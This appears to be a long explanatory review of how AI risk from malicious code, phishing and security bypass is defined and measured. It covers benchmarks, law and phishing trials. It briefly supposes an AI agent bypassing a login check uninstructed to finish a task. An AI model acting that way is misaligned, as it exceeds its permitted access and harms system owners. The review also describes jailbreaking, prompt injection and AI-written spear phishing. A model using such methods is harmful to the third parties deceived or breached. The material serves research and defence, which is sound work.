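# Malicious code and security bypass with multimodal AI models: how the risk category is defined, scoped and measured

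## What is this risk category?

This risk category covers the use of AI models to write malicious code or to get past the protections on other people's systems. Malicious code is software that does something unauthorised and harms a computer system or the data on it. The category is part of cybersecurity, which classifications of AI risk usually include. A user might ask a chatbot for a program that steals saved passwords, or for an email that would persuade an employee to open its attachment. Many current models are multimodal, meaning they take in or produce pictures, sound or video as well as text, so users can make more kinds of requests and developers have more to check.

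The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) that AI lets attackers magnify the reach of existing kinds of attack. Its examples include better material for phishing (tricking people into giving up credentials or data, or into running something harmful) and deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people). Defenders use the same technology to search source code for flaws, so much of it is dual-use, meaning useful for both attack and defence. Experts GAO consulted said there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do in either role. A percentage in this field is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted, which often depends on a few terms that sound interchangeable.

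### From pictures and words to code and actions

A language model is a program that continues text piece by piece with whatever its training makes likely. A multimodal model does the same with more kinds of data. GPT-4, which OpenAI announced in 2023, took images and text as input and returned text, according to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the GPT models.

The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the safety document OpenAI published with the model, describes how OpenAI trained the version of GPT-4 that can read images. OpenAI first trained the model to predict the next word in a document, using a large body of text and images from the internet and licensed sources. It then adjusted the model by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes the model towards outputs that human trainers prefer. Later in training, it also strengthened refusals by adding examples of requests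 that the model should decline.

A program is text, and a model that has learned from enough programs can continue one much as it continues an essay. The model receives a picture as a series of numbers and processes them together with the words, so a designer can show it a sketch of a web page and ask for the code for that page. Systems differ in what other forms of output they can produce. GPT-4V read pictures but wrote only text, and in 2023 OpenAI worried about users who would pair its text with pictures from a separate image generator. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, for a later model, focused mostly on speech input and output but also covered text and images.

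A model that acts through tools is called an agent. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes an agent as typically at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", ordinary software that gives the model tools. (The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where most of the literature writes AI.) The model still only produces output, such as a line that names a tool and how to use it. The scaffolding carries out that line, for example by running a command or clicking a button on a screen, and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next line. An agent can therefore run a program it has written, while a chatbot without tools can only write one.

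### What an attack harms

Security specialists sort harm to a system into three types: loss of confidentiality, loss of integrity and loss of availability. *Data Integrity* (Cawthra, Ekstrom et al., 2020), a NIST guide for organisations that want to protect their data, gives the standard definitions. Confidentiality means keeping to the authorised limits on who may see information, and it fails when a stranger reads a patient's medical file. Integrity means guarding information against improper change or destruction, and it fails when someone alters a company's payroll records to raise their own pay. Availability means that people can access and use information reliably and when they need it, and it fails when an attack takes down a clinic's appointment system.

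One program can cause several kinds of harm at once. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that nobody can use them, which most people would call a loss of availability. Cawthra and colleagues class it as an attack on integrity, because the encryption alters the data without permission. Both descriptions are right, and the disagreement doesn't matter unless someone counts the two harms as separate incidents.

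The definition of malicious code depends heavily on the word "unauthorised". A company's administrator routinely encrypts disks and deletes accounts, using programs that would be criminal for an intruder to run. Researchers who label code written by a model cannot always tell legitimate programs from malicious ones by reading the code alone, so they have devised various tests to distinguish them.

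### An invented case

A user might upload a picture of a bank's login page and ask a multimodal model for a copy that collects passwords.

The input is an image and a sentence, and if the model complies, the output is code for a phishing web page. Customers would mistake the page for their bank's and type in their passwords, which would breach confidentiality. Someone who then used the passwords to change a customer's payment instructions would also compromise integrity.

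The case is awkward because little in it is suspicious on its own. Anyone can photograph a login page, web designers routinely rebuild pages from pictures, and every honest login page collects passwords. The harm lies in the deception and in who ends up with the passwords. In 2023, OpenAI gave its model extra safety training on requests whose text and image were each harmless alone but harmful together. The hypothetical user here makes the harm easier to recognize by stating the purpose in words.

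### Two meanings of "bypass"

Descriptions of this category often use the phrase "bypassing security protocols", which can mean two things. It can mean defeating a security control, which is a protection on the targeted system, such as a login check or a malware scanner. It can also mean defeating a safeguard, which is a protection on the AI model itself, such as its trained refusals or a filter on its inputs. Defeating a safeguard is usually called jailbreaking. The risk category concerns defeating security controls on other people's systems, though a person may have to jailbreak a model first.

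Bypassing a website's security controls is easy to confuse with bypassing a model's own safeguards, because writers use "bypass" for both. In its 2023 system card, OpenAI warned that a model able to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs, could help to "bypass security measures intended for botware", which are security controls on other people's websites. In the same card, OpenAI said it had rerun its text-only safety tests with images in place of some of the words to make sure that images gave no easy way to "bypass our text-only mitigations", which are safeguards on its own model.

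In the login-page case the safeguard is whatever makes the model decline to build the page, and the security control is the bank's check on who is logging in. Suppose the model declines, and the user tries other approaches until it gives way. The user has then defeated a safeguard, while the bank's customers are no worse off until somebody puts the page online and lures them to it. Or suppose the model builds the page at the first request. Nobody has jailbroken anything, and the customers are in just as much danger. (The bank's check may even work perfectly throughout. It asks for the right password, and the thief has it.)

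Jailbreaking is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of harm, and people also use jailbreaks to get hateful or violent material that has nothing to do with computers. A study that reports how often researchers got a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse measures the model's safeguards. To find out whether the resulting code would get past a real login check or malware scanner, researchers have to run it or have someone competent examine it.

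### Misuse, attacks on models, and accidents

Misuse here means that a person uses a model to cause harm. Official documents increasingly separate it from other problems in AI and computer security. A NIST bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), distinguishes cyberattacks that target AI systems from harms that arise from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST's Cyber AI Profile, a preliminary draft of guidelines, similarly divides an organisation's work into securing its own AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that other people carry out with AI, which is the only one of the three that concerns misuse.

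In an attack on a model, the AI system is the target. For example, a bank might run an AI assistant for its customers, and a criminal might plant instructions in a document that the assistant will read, hoping it will follow them and reveal account details. Specialists call this prompt injection, and it belongs to the field of adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), a NIST draft open for comment until 18 December 2026, provides a taxonomy and glossary for the field. NIST (2026) described the draft on its release as focused on attacks on agents.

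The security company Sophos builds on this division in *A double-edged bleeding edge*, which separates malicious use of AI from malicious targeting of AI. Malicious use covers AI-written code, fake websites and phishing lures, so the copied login page would go there. Sophos separates the two because they call for different defences. Criminals who use AI mostly produce familiar attacks in greater number and at greater speed, and existing detection tools may still catch many of them. Attacks on AI exploit what an organisation has chosen to trust, so policy and careful design help more against them. Sophos also points out that a headline such as a 300% rise in "AI-related incidents" means nothing if the count mixes a phishing email written by a chatbot with a coding agent that installed a tampered software package by mistake. That criticism seems right, and it applies to a fair number of published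 counts.

The line between misusing a model and attacking it is not always clear. A jailbreak is an attack on a model's safeguards, but the person attempting it is usually the model's user, and the intended victim may be someone else. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a set of security tests that Meta applied to its Llama 3 models, helps sort such cases by who bears the harm. It counts automated phishing as a risk to third parties. It counts prompt injection as a risk to the application built on the model, along with requests that the model run malicious code in its code interpreter, the workspace where some chatbots execute programs. In the code interpreter case, the user misuses the model, but the system in danger belongs to the service that hosts it.

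Writing insecure code by accident is a separate problem from generating malicious code. Suppose a developer at a bank asks a model for a genuine login page, and the code contains a flaw that would let an outsider in. The result could be as costly as a theft, but nobody intended harm and the model had no reason to refuse. Both problems are often grouped under "cybersecurity", but Meta's results suggest that a model's score on one is a poor guide to its score on the other. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the larger models in the family generated more insecure code than the smaller ones, while Meta found no significant susceptibility to generating malicious code.

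An agent can also do damage that nobody asked for. NIST, NSA and CISA call an action "uninstructed" when neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take it, and they reserve the term "control incident" for significant uninstructed actions that breach the operator's restrictions. An agent that bypassed a login check because that was the quickest way to finish a harmless task would fit this description. It would have defeated a security control, but this would not be misuse, because no person wanted it done.

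### When safety documents took up cyber misuse

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4V, dated 25 September 2023, is an early example of a safety document for an image-reading model with a "Cybersecurity" heading. OpenAI listed only one evaluation under that heading, a test of ability that measured how accurately the model solved CAPTCHAs from public datasets. For other areas, such as illicit behaviour and the identification of people in photographs, OpenAI also measured how often the model refused. It listed no refusal test under cybersecurity and no test of any kind for malware or phishing.

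OpenAI's other checks left the same gap. It sampled early users' requests from July and August 2023 to see, among other things, how common CAPTCHA-solving was. The outside experts it asked to probe the model gave their most useful feedback in six areas, from medical advice to hateful content, but cybersecurity was not one of them. After further training, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice in OpenAI's internal tests, but OpenAI did not say whether any of those requests concerned code.

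This narrow scope is understandable for 2023. CAPTCHAs were the obvious case where reading a picture was enough to defeat a security control, and a model that answered only in text could do little else to a website. Broader lists soon followed. By 2024, *SafeBench* (Ying, Liu and colleagues), a collection of harmful test requests for models that read images, had given malware generation its own entry under cybersecurity.

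## When does code written by a model count as malicious?

A category for malware generation in a list of harmful requests is useful only if researchers can decide which programs belong in it. The usual starting point is NIST's glossary, which defines malicious code as software or firmware (the software built into a device such as a router) intended to carry out "an unauthorized process" that would harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A closely related US government definition, reprinted in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, also includes scripts. This helps because a chatbot asked for code may respond with a script of a few dozen lines.

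NIST's definition combines a harmful effect, a lack of authorisation and an intention, but NIST does not always require all three. Its glossary collects definitions from many of its publications. One covers any program written to carry out "annoying or harmful actions", whether or not anybody authorised it. Another requires an adversary to have designed the software and to operate it. A third, from a guide to handling security incidents, covers only code that "successfully infects a host". This third definition suits people who clean up infections, but it excludes any program that a model has written and nobody has yet released.

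The differences between definitions of "malicious" rarely matter for ordinary malware, because investigators tend to find it on a victim's machine after it has run and done damage without the owner's permission. A researcher may see code from a model much earlier, in a chat window, before anyone has run it or chosen a target. It then matters a good deal whether "malicious" depends on what the code does, what the user intends, whether the owner of the target system has agreed, or whether the program works.

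### Hard cases

A remote administration tool lets a technician operate a computer from somewhere else by viewing its screen, copying files and running commands. An intruder wants the same functions, so a test based on effect would have to classify help-desk tools and spyware the same way. Authorisation is a better test because it treats the tool as legitimate on laptops whose owner has agreed to it and malicious on anyone else's. But a model asked to write the tool cannot determine where the user will install it. Some features make a bad purpose more likely, such as hiding the tool from the person using the computer, though a company investigating theft by its own staff might want that too.

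Organisations hire penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. A tester's script may defeat a login check just as a criminal's would, so judged by effect alone it is malicious. It is not malicious under NIST's main definition, because the owner has authorised the process. Such authorisation usually covers named systems for a fixed period. If the tester runs the same script on a supplier's server that the contract leaves out, the process is unauthorised, even though the tester still means well.

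The reverse happens when a researcher keeps a malware sample. The researcher means no harm, owns the machine that stores the sample and runs it only on an isolated system, if at all. Specialists would still call it malware, presumably because its author wrote it to do damage. So the intention in NIST's definition is best read as that of the code's author, which may differ from that of its current holder. That reading works less well if the researcher asks a model for a new sample to test a malware scanner. The researcher is the only person involved and means no harm, but the program would do just as much damage if it leaked.

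A harmless fragment of a harmful program is even harder to classify. Ransomware and backup software both need a routine that encrypts files. If a user asks a model for only that routine, the code works as described and harms nobody. The user could then get the other parts through equally ordinary requests. Only the user's intention connects these requests, and no single request has to reveal it.

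Suppose a user asks for a program that steals passwords, and the model writes one that crashes at the first line. The program has no adverse impact, but it still meets a definition of malicious code based on what someone intended the code to do. A researcher studying the model's safeguards would reasonably count this as a failure because the model complied, while one studying danger to the public would reasonably not count it. Either approach is fine if the researcher states which one they used.

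Authorisation decides more of these cases than the other tests do. But it depends on the user and the target, and a model cannot determine it from the code or verify it from the request.

### Judging a request by its content

Since users can claim any purpose, a developer might ignore the claim. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, argue for basing refusals on the technical content of a request. They wrote two requests for identical actions, which amounted to collecting files likely to hold credentials from a company's cloud storage and then clearing the logs. Only the opening words differed, but three leading models refused one request and complied with the other. This shows that stated purpose alone can decide the outcome, though a single pair of requests does not show how often it does.

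Linder and colleagues had security experts label a set of requests while disregarding any stated intent. They revised their categories whenever two similar-looking requests seemed to deserve different answers, and ended up with five ratings:

- how much of an attack the response would complete
- how much harm the attack could do
- how much expertise the response demonstrates
- how much it could help a defender
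- how often legitimate users make such a request

The first rating rises with how much the model contributes to an attack. Searching a private codebase for security flaws is a minimal contribution, because finding a flaw is only the first step. Writing a program that exploits the flaw is a meaningful contribution. If the model also finds targets and runs the program against them, the experts call this full or near-full automation.

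The experts' ratings can separate requests that older schemes treat alike. Linder and colleagues compare two requests for help making software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on network equipment. Three established attack classifications each put both requests in the same category. The experts rated the Windows request low-risk and quite common among legitimate users. They rated the network request medium-risk and quite uncommon, and thought it required far more expertise.

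This is a sensible way to organise a refusal decision, but it still depends partly on inferring intention. A request that legitimate users rarely make gets a worse rating partly because rarity is a weak sign of bad intent, as Linder and colleagues acknowledge. The content of a request also doesn't show whether the user is authorised, so a tester with a signed contract gets the same answer as a thief. Linder and colleagues suggest that developers could give verified professionals more access. The ratings also depend on judgement. The experts disagreed, for example, about how much experience one credential-extraction task required. And because the method assesses one request at a time, someone can defeat it by splitting a task into harmless-looking parts. Linder and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend further controls that look across requests.

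### Code requests and knowledge requests

A simpler approach is to classify requests by the form of the answer rather than by purpose. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026) divides harmful requests into those for a working program and those for information in ordinary language. Asking for a keylogger, which records what somebody types, is a code request, while asking how keyloggers work is a knowledge request. The verb does not matter, so a request to "develop" something counts as a knowledge request if the expected answer is a plan.

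They separate code from explanations because a program is ready to use, while a person must still apply an explanation. They also point out that defenders depend on open discussion of attacks, so refusing to explain does harm too. When a test mixes both kinds of request, a single refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines, doesn't show which kind the model refuses. A model that writes malware but won't discuss it could score the same as one that discusses malware but won't write it, though most people would much prefer the second.

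Young and Moody started with 17,175 requests from four public benchmarks and kept 3,133 after removing duplicates and filtering. Of these, 473 came from RMCBench, 320 from MalwareBench and 1,820 from CySecBench, all of which concern cybersecurity. The other 520 came from AdvBench, a general collection of harmful requests. Five language models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, then labelled every request as code or knowledge, using the same instructions and eight worked examples. Each request took the label that at least three models gave it.

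The vote produced 1,618 code requests and 1,515 knowledge requests. After a final check of length and quality, the published sets contained 1,554 code requests and 388 knowledge requests. The knowledge set is small because Young and Moody kept only the knowledge requests from AdvBench and left out more than a thousand from CySecBench.

### How far the judges agreed

To measure agreement, Young and Moody used Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for three or more judges who sort items into categories. Raw agreement can flatter a panel. Two judges who label at random, each choosing "code" half the time, will still match on half the items. Kappa corrects for this:

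κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement, the share of pairs of judges who gave an item the same label, averaged over all items. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the judges use each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Young and Moody report a kappa of 0.876, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.862 to 0.888. By a common convention, any kappa above 0.8 is "almost perfect". If chance agreement is 0.5, observed agreement is 0.5 + 0.876 × 0.5, or about 0.94. The same figure can be calculated from their vote counts. All five judges agreed on 2,170 requests, so all ten pairs of judges matched. The vote was four to one on 194 requests, which leaves six matching pairs, and three to two on 124, which leaves four. The average share of matching pairs over these 2,488 requests is 0.939.

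The calculation excludes the other 645 requests because at least one judge returned an error or an unreadable answer for each. Google's model did so 430 times. The paper says that every request reached three matching votes, but its breakdown includes some majorities of only two. A later paper by the same researchers counts 98 of these requests as ambiguous. These details don't change the overall finding, but the agreement was slightly weaker than it looks.

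Kappa is also hard to interpret when nearly every item belongs in one category. On the RMCBench requests it was −0.001, which would normally mean that the judges agreed no more often than chance, although the panel's majority label was "code" for all 473. When judges use one label almost all the time, the agreement expected by chance is close to 1, which leaves almost no room to measure agreement beyond chance. On the MalwareBench requests every judge chose "code" every time, so the formula gives zero divided by zero, though Young and Moody report a kappa of 1. Kappa is more informative for CySecBench because that benchmark contains many requests of both kinds. It was 0.775 there, noticeably lower than the overall result.

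The number of requests labelled as code also varied between individual judges. Alibaba's model labelled 1,853 of the 3,133 requests as code, while Zhipu's labelled 1,467, and neither had more than two errors. A study that used only one of them would have produced a rather different set of "malicious code" requests.

### What the agreement leaves open

Young and Moody did not compare the judges with human labellers. They cite earlier work in which GPT-4's safety ratings of conversations matched the reference ratings about as well as a typical human's did, but that was a different task, and models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

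The judges had a definition and eight examples, so a high kappa mainly shows that the rule is clear enough to follow. Even perfect agreement would not show that form is the right basis for sorting requests, because five judges could agree just as well on whether each request contained more than twenty words.

Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, try to answer this objection with a larger set of requests and a new panel. They took 6,675 requests from eight collections, and a majority of the judges labelled 4,748 as code and 1,923 as knowledge. Kappa fell to 0.767, which they attribute to harder material. One judge disagreed with the rest unusually often, and without that judge kappa would have been 0.832. On the 3,133 requests from the first study, the new panel gave the same label as the first panel 94.45% of the time. Young and Moody conclude that the distinction is real and does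 not depend on the judges, because the two panels had no judge in common.

The two panels shared one judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next, and the new panel included an updated version of Zhipu's earlier judge. More importantly, both panels used the same instructions and examples. The result is good evidence that different models can apply the rule consistently, but much weaker evidence that the rule separates more dangerous requests from less dangerous ones.

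The larger set also shows that "code" in this scheme does not mean "malicious code". It includes 1,377 requests from Scam2Prompt, a collection of innocent-looking developer requests that state no harmful purpose but can lead a model to put links to scam websites into its code. The judges labelled 971 of them as code requests, which was correct under their instructions. The user in such a case may be the victim, and the best response is code without those links, not a refusal.

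The second panel could not classify four requests, each for a game or an app that promotes some kind of harm. The judges split evenly over whether each was a request for software or for an idea. Such a game need not damage any computer or data, so it could be vile without being malicious code. *Think Before You Code* (2026) uses "harmful" in a similarly broad way, for programs that work normally but carry harmful text in their comments or variable names. A reader who sees a figure for "harmful code" should check which kind of harm the researchers counted.

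Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, mention an unpublished test in which thirteen coding models refused requests for knowledge far more often than requests for code. If a finished program is more dangerous than an explanation, models should refuse code requests more often. But the first published knowledge set came entirely from AdvBench, whose requests range well beyond computing, while most of the code set concerned cybersecurity, so comparing those sets would vary the subject as well as the form of the request. A fairer test would ask for a program and an explanation of the same technique.

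Both sets of labels describe requests. The labelling did not require a model to respond to them, so the labels cannot show whether the resulting code would run. All the requests were text, whereas in the bank example part of the request is a picture of the login page. A judge would have to see that picture to know what the user wanted.

### How criminal law treats hacking tools

Legislators dealt with dual-use programs long before chatbots could write them, and they relied heavily on intent. Intent is easier for a court to judge than for a model, because a court can examine a person's conduct, messages, payments and contracts after the event, while a model has to answer when the request arrives.

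The Budapest Convention of 2001 is a treaty that requires its members to criminalise certain computer offences. Article 6, as printed in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), concerns tools for breaking into systems, intercepting data, or interfering with data or systems. It covers anyone who intentionally and without right produces, sells, procures or distributes a program "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" such an offence. The person must also intend that somebody use the program to commit one of these offences. Possession with the same intention also counts, although a state may require that the person possess a minimum number of items.

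The word "primarily" was a compromise. According to the official commentary, the drafters considered covering only tools with no lawful use, but feared that prosecutors could hardly ever prove that a tool had none. They also rejected covering every tool, because guilt would then depend on intention alone. The compromise usually excludes dual-use programs such as remote administration tools. Article 6 further protects security professionals by excluding tools for "authorised testing or protection of a computer system". States may opt out of most of the article, but they must at least criminalise the sale and distribution of passwords and access codes.

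Article 7 of the European Union's *Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) uses much of the same language. It requires member states to punish people who make or distribute such programs "without right and with the intention that it be used" for an attack. States may exclude minor cases, and the article does not mention simple possession. It also has no separate exception for testing. But according to the directive's preamble, as reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal, the requirement of direct intent is meant to protect people who make tools for legitimate purposes, even if those tools are "particularly suitable" for an attack.

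Article 11 of the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, follows the Budapest model. It combines a program's primary purpose with the person's intention, and it exempts authorised testing and protection. States that join either convention must write the offence into their own law.

British law is broader. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, listed under *Computer misuse offences*, applies to "any article", including any program or electronic data, whatever its main purpose. It is an offence to make, adapt or supply an article intending it to be used to commit a computer offence or help commit one, or to supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" in that way. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The official notes to the *Police and Justice Act 2006* (2006), which created the section, describe a third offence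 of obtaining an article in order to supply it. The current text also covers people who obtain one for their own use, which would include someone who gets a tool from a chatbot intending to attack with it.

The file-encrypting routine is not designed primarily for crime, so on its own it would probably fall outside Article 6 of the Budapest Convention. But under section 3A, a person who makes it to assist a ransomware attack commits an offence, however ordinary the code. The distinction between code and knowledge also matters less in Britain, because a file of written instructions counts as electronic data too. None of these laws punishes a researcher for keeping a malware sample without a criminal purpose.

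Section 3A has no explicit exception for penetration testers. What protects them is that access with the owner's permission is not an offence in the first place, so a tool made for that access does not serve one. People who publish testing tools have more to worry about, because they may well believe that some strangers will misuse them. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, which guides prosecutors in England and Wales, says that mere suspicion of misuse is not enough. Prosecutors should consider who could get the tool, for instance whether the supplier sent it to a vetted list of professionals or posted it openly. They should also ask:

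- whether the developer made it solely to commit an offence
- whether legitimate sellers offer it widely
- whether people widely use it for lawful purposes
- whether it has a large installed base
- how its use in the offence compares with its original purpose

Several of these questions have no useful answer for a program that a model has just written for one person. The program has no sellers or other users, so a prosecutor would have to rely more on what it does and what the person said about it. The conversation with the model could be important evidence.

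Prosecutors might not need section 3A for the copied bank login page. The Crown Prosecution Service suggests they could charge phishing and cloned websites under the Fraud Act instead. Making or supplying articles for use in fraud carries up to ten years in prison, five times the maximum for making a hacking tool.

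## Which kinds of cyber misuse does the category cover?

The copied bank login page is a tool for phishing, which is probably the most familiar misuse in the category. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a test of filters that screen text for harmful content, groups phishing with malware, cyberattacks and the exploitation of software flaws under cybersecurity. The risk category also includes session hijacking, which means taking over a connection that a legitimate user has already logged in to, and authentication bypass, which means gaining access without passing the identity check that the system should have required.

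Phishing, session hijacking and authentication bypass could each let a thief into the same bank account. A phisher tricks the customer into giving up the password, and the bank's login check then works as designed. A session hijacker takes over the customer's session after login and so doesn't need the password. An authentication bypass exploits bank software that fails to check who is requesting access, so the customer may have done nothing. A defence against one of these attacks may therefore do little against the others. For example, a customer who never falls for a fake email is still exposed if the bank's website has a private page that fails to check for a login.

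The usual definitions come from two public catalogues maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit organisation. ATT&CK describes what attackers do, and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) describes mistakes in software and hardware that attackers can exploit. Phishing and session hijacking fit ATT&CK better because they are attacker behaviour, while authentication bypass fits CWE better because it depends on a mistake in the target. The definitions are the same whether or not the attacker used AI.

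The table also includes malware, ransomware and exploit development (turning a known software flaw into a working attack). The rows overlap, since ransomware is a kind of malware and attackers often deliver malware by phishing.

| Misuse | What it depends on | What the attacker gets | Help a model could give | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | A person's trust | Credentials, data or a way into a device | Persuasive text, a fake web page | Email authentication, filters, training, security keys |
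| Session hijacking | A login already made | Use of the account without a password | A program, or text that lures the victim | Trusted devices, short sessions, monitoring of logins |
| Authentication bypass | A flawed or missing identity check | Access without a valid login | An analysis of code or settings | Repairing the software, testing every sensitive function |
| Malware | A device that will run it | Data, control or disruption | A program | Malware scanners, limits on what may run |
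| Exploit development | A flaw in software | A reliable way to use the flaw | An analysis, then a program | Prompt updates, finding flaws first |
| Ransomware | Files the victim needs | Payment for restoring them | A program, a ransom note | Separate backups, divided networks |

### Phishing

MITRE's *Phishing* (2020) defines phishing as "electronically delivered social engineering", or manipulating people through electronic messages. Attackers use it to get into a victim's systems. The message may contain a link or an attachment, arrive through social media, or ask the victim to phone a number. Phishing that targets a particular person, company or industry is called spear phishing.

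A model can help with phishing mainly by writing the messages. It can write fluently in a language the attacker doesn't speak, and adapt the message to each recipient if it has some facts about them. An agent with web access can look for those facts, and a model that writes code can build the page the message links to. A phishing email is hard to place in Young and Moody's division between code and knowledge. Asking for one would presumably count as a knowledge request because the email is ordinary language, but the finished email is as ready to use as a program.

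Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intent, so stricter refusals would also hinder legitimate users.

Recipients therefore have to provide much of the defence. MITRE recommends email authentication, which checks whether a message really came from the domain it names. This can stop a criminal from forging the bank's address, but not from registering a similar one. Organisations can also scan attachments and links, block risky file types and train their staff.

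Rozema (2025) studied 12,511 employees of one company and found that training had no significant effect on clicks on phishing emails. The choice of email mattered far more, with click rates rising from 7.0% to 15.0% as the lures became harder to recognise. Because a change of lure alone can double the click rate, rates from different trials are hard to compare.

AI models may help filter phishing emails. Heiding and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. It detected 97.25% of the phishing emails and raised no false alarms, but 18 legitimate emails are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. A filter that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate emails, too many for practical use, would have about a one-in-twenty chance of raising no false alarms on 18 emails.

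### Trials with real recipients

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) reports an early trial of AI-written phishing with 112 people. Click rates were 19–28% for generic phishing emails, 30–44% for emails from OpenAI's GPT model, and 69–79% for emails based on the V-Triad, a set of rules that people use to make phishing credible. Combining GPT with the V-Triad gave 43–81%, a range too wide to show whether the combination helped.

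Heiding and a partly different team then ran a second trial, which appeared first as *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) and in 2026 as a journal article. They recruited 101 people in and around universities and randomly divided them into four groups, each sent a different kind of email. The click rate was 12% for an edited spam email, 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for emails that AI had researched and written without help, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct.

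Heiding and colleagues concluded that the AI performed on par with human experts, which fits their results, but the comparison has several weaknesses. Each group had only about 25 people, so a 95% confidence interval around 54% runs from roughly 35% to 73%. The emails also differed in the information they used. The AI emails drew on details such as a person's projects and interests, while the experts' emails used only general knowledge of where the person studied or worked. Part of the narrowing of the gap since 2023 came from the human-designed emails doing much worse than they had that year. Participants had also signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails", which may have made them more likely to click.

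*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that 12 of 108 older volunteers clicked when sent AI-written phishing emails. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether other emails would have done better or worse.

In a much larger trial, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested personalised emails on 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, as part of the university's regular security training. Earlier large-scale studies include *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats* (2025), in which Weinz, Zannone and colleagues tested AI-written phishing in three organisations but did not tailor the emails to individuals.

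Czybik and colleagues searched the web for each employee's email address and found public information about 4,010 people. Language models turned that information into short profiles and then into personalised emails for 3,310 of them. A senior researcher personally wrote emails to another 100, using the same kind of information and spending seven minutes on each. The remaining employees received a generic email, either a survey invitation written by GPT-4o or a password-reset message written by a person.

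The personalised AI emails had a click rate of 10.0%, against 3.7% for the generic AI email and 4.1% for the generic human one. The researcher's personalised emails reached 24.2%. (The 10.0% is a share of emails sent, while the other rates are shares of emails delivered. Counted in the same way as the others, it would be 10.4%.)

Czybik and colleagues say that personalisation by AI "almost triples" the click rate, but this probably overstates its effect because the groups contained different kinds of people. Only employees with public information about them could receive a personalised email, while most of those who got a generic one had none. To check for this, the researchers also sent generic emails to 600 employees who did have public information. These employees clicked more often than other recipients of generic emails, at an average of roughly 6% across the subgroups. Among employees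 with public information, personalisation therefore seems to have raised the click rate from about 6% to about 10%, which is less than double. This comparison is fairer, although the check groups were small and the estimate is rough.

The gap between the human author and the models is harder to interpret because it is based on 24 clicks and one person's skill. The models were also small, run on the researchers' own hardware, and well behind the leading models of the time. Czybik and colleagues treat the human result as an upper bound on what better models could achieve, but there is no obvious reason to accept that, since a better model could exceed what one researcher can do in seven minutes.

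Personalised emails are much cheaper to produce with AI than by hand. Czybik and colleagues estimate that each AI email costs about $0.03, or roughly 30 cents per click. The researcher needed nearly 12 hours to write 100 emails, or about half an hour of skilled work per click. For a criminal with thousands of addresses, that difference may matter more than the click rate. The university's commercial mail filter flagged only one of the 3,949 attack emails the researchers tested it on.

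Employees knew that a phishing exercise was coming, although not exactly when, and many had taken part in earlier ones, which probably lowered the click rates. But a click is only the first step of an attack, and some people who click on a link will stop when they see the page. Neither this trial nor the one with 101 people measured whether anyone would have typed in a password.

Unexpectedly, people with the longest profiles clicked on only about 6% of the personalised emails, compared with more than 12% for people with short or medium profiles. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models paraphrased rich profiles more loosely, which made the emails less specific. Their measurements support this only modestly, since the typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a shorter one, a difference recipients would hardly notice. People with a large public presence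 may instead get more unsolicited invitations and be more wary of them.

### Ratings and simulated victims

Sending people deceptive emails that name their real colleagues is hard to justify, so some researchers ask participants to judge emails instead. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) describes a study in which one group saw AI-written spear phishing and another saw real phishing emails. Both groups also saw harmless emails and rated how suspicious the messages looked.

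In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) used ratings to examine personalisation more closely. They asked 180 working adults in the United States for their workplace, job, responsibilities, a colleague's name and a project they shared with that colleague. GPT-4o then wrote each person up to eight phishing emails at four levels of detail. The lowest level used only the workplace, and the highest also used the colleague and the project. Participants knew that all the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was and said what they would do with it.

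Each extra level of detail raised the rating by 2.40 points out of 100 and the odds of saying "open the link" by 28%. Over the three steps from the lowest level to the highest, that adds up to about 7 points and roughly double the odds. More detail also made the other participants less likely to say they would report the email and more likely to say they would delete it. This could matter to an employer, because a security team can warn other staff only if someone reports the email.

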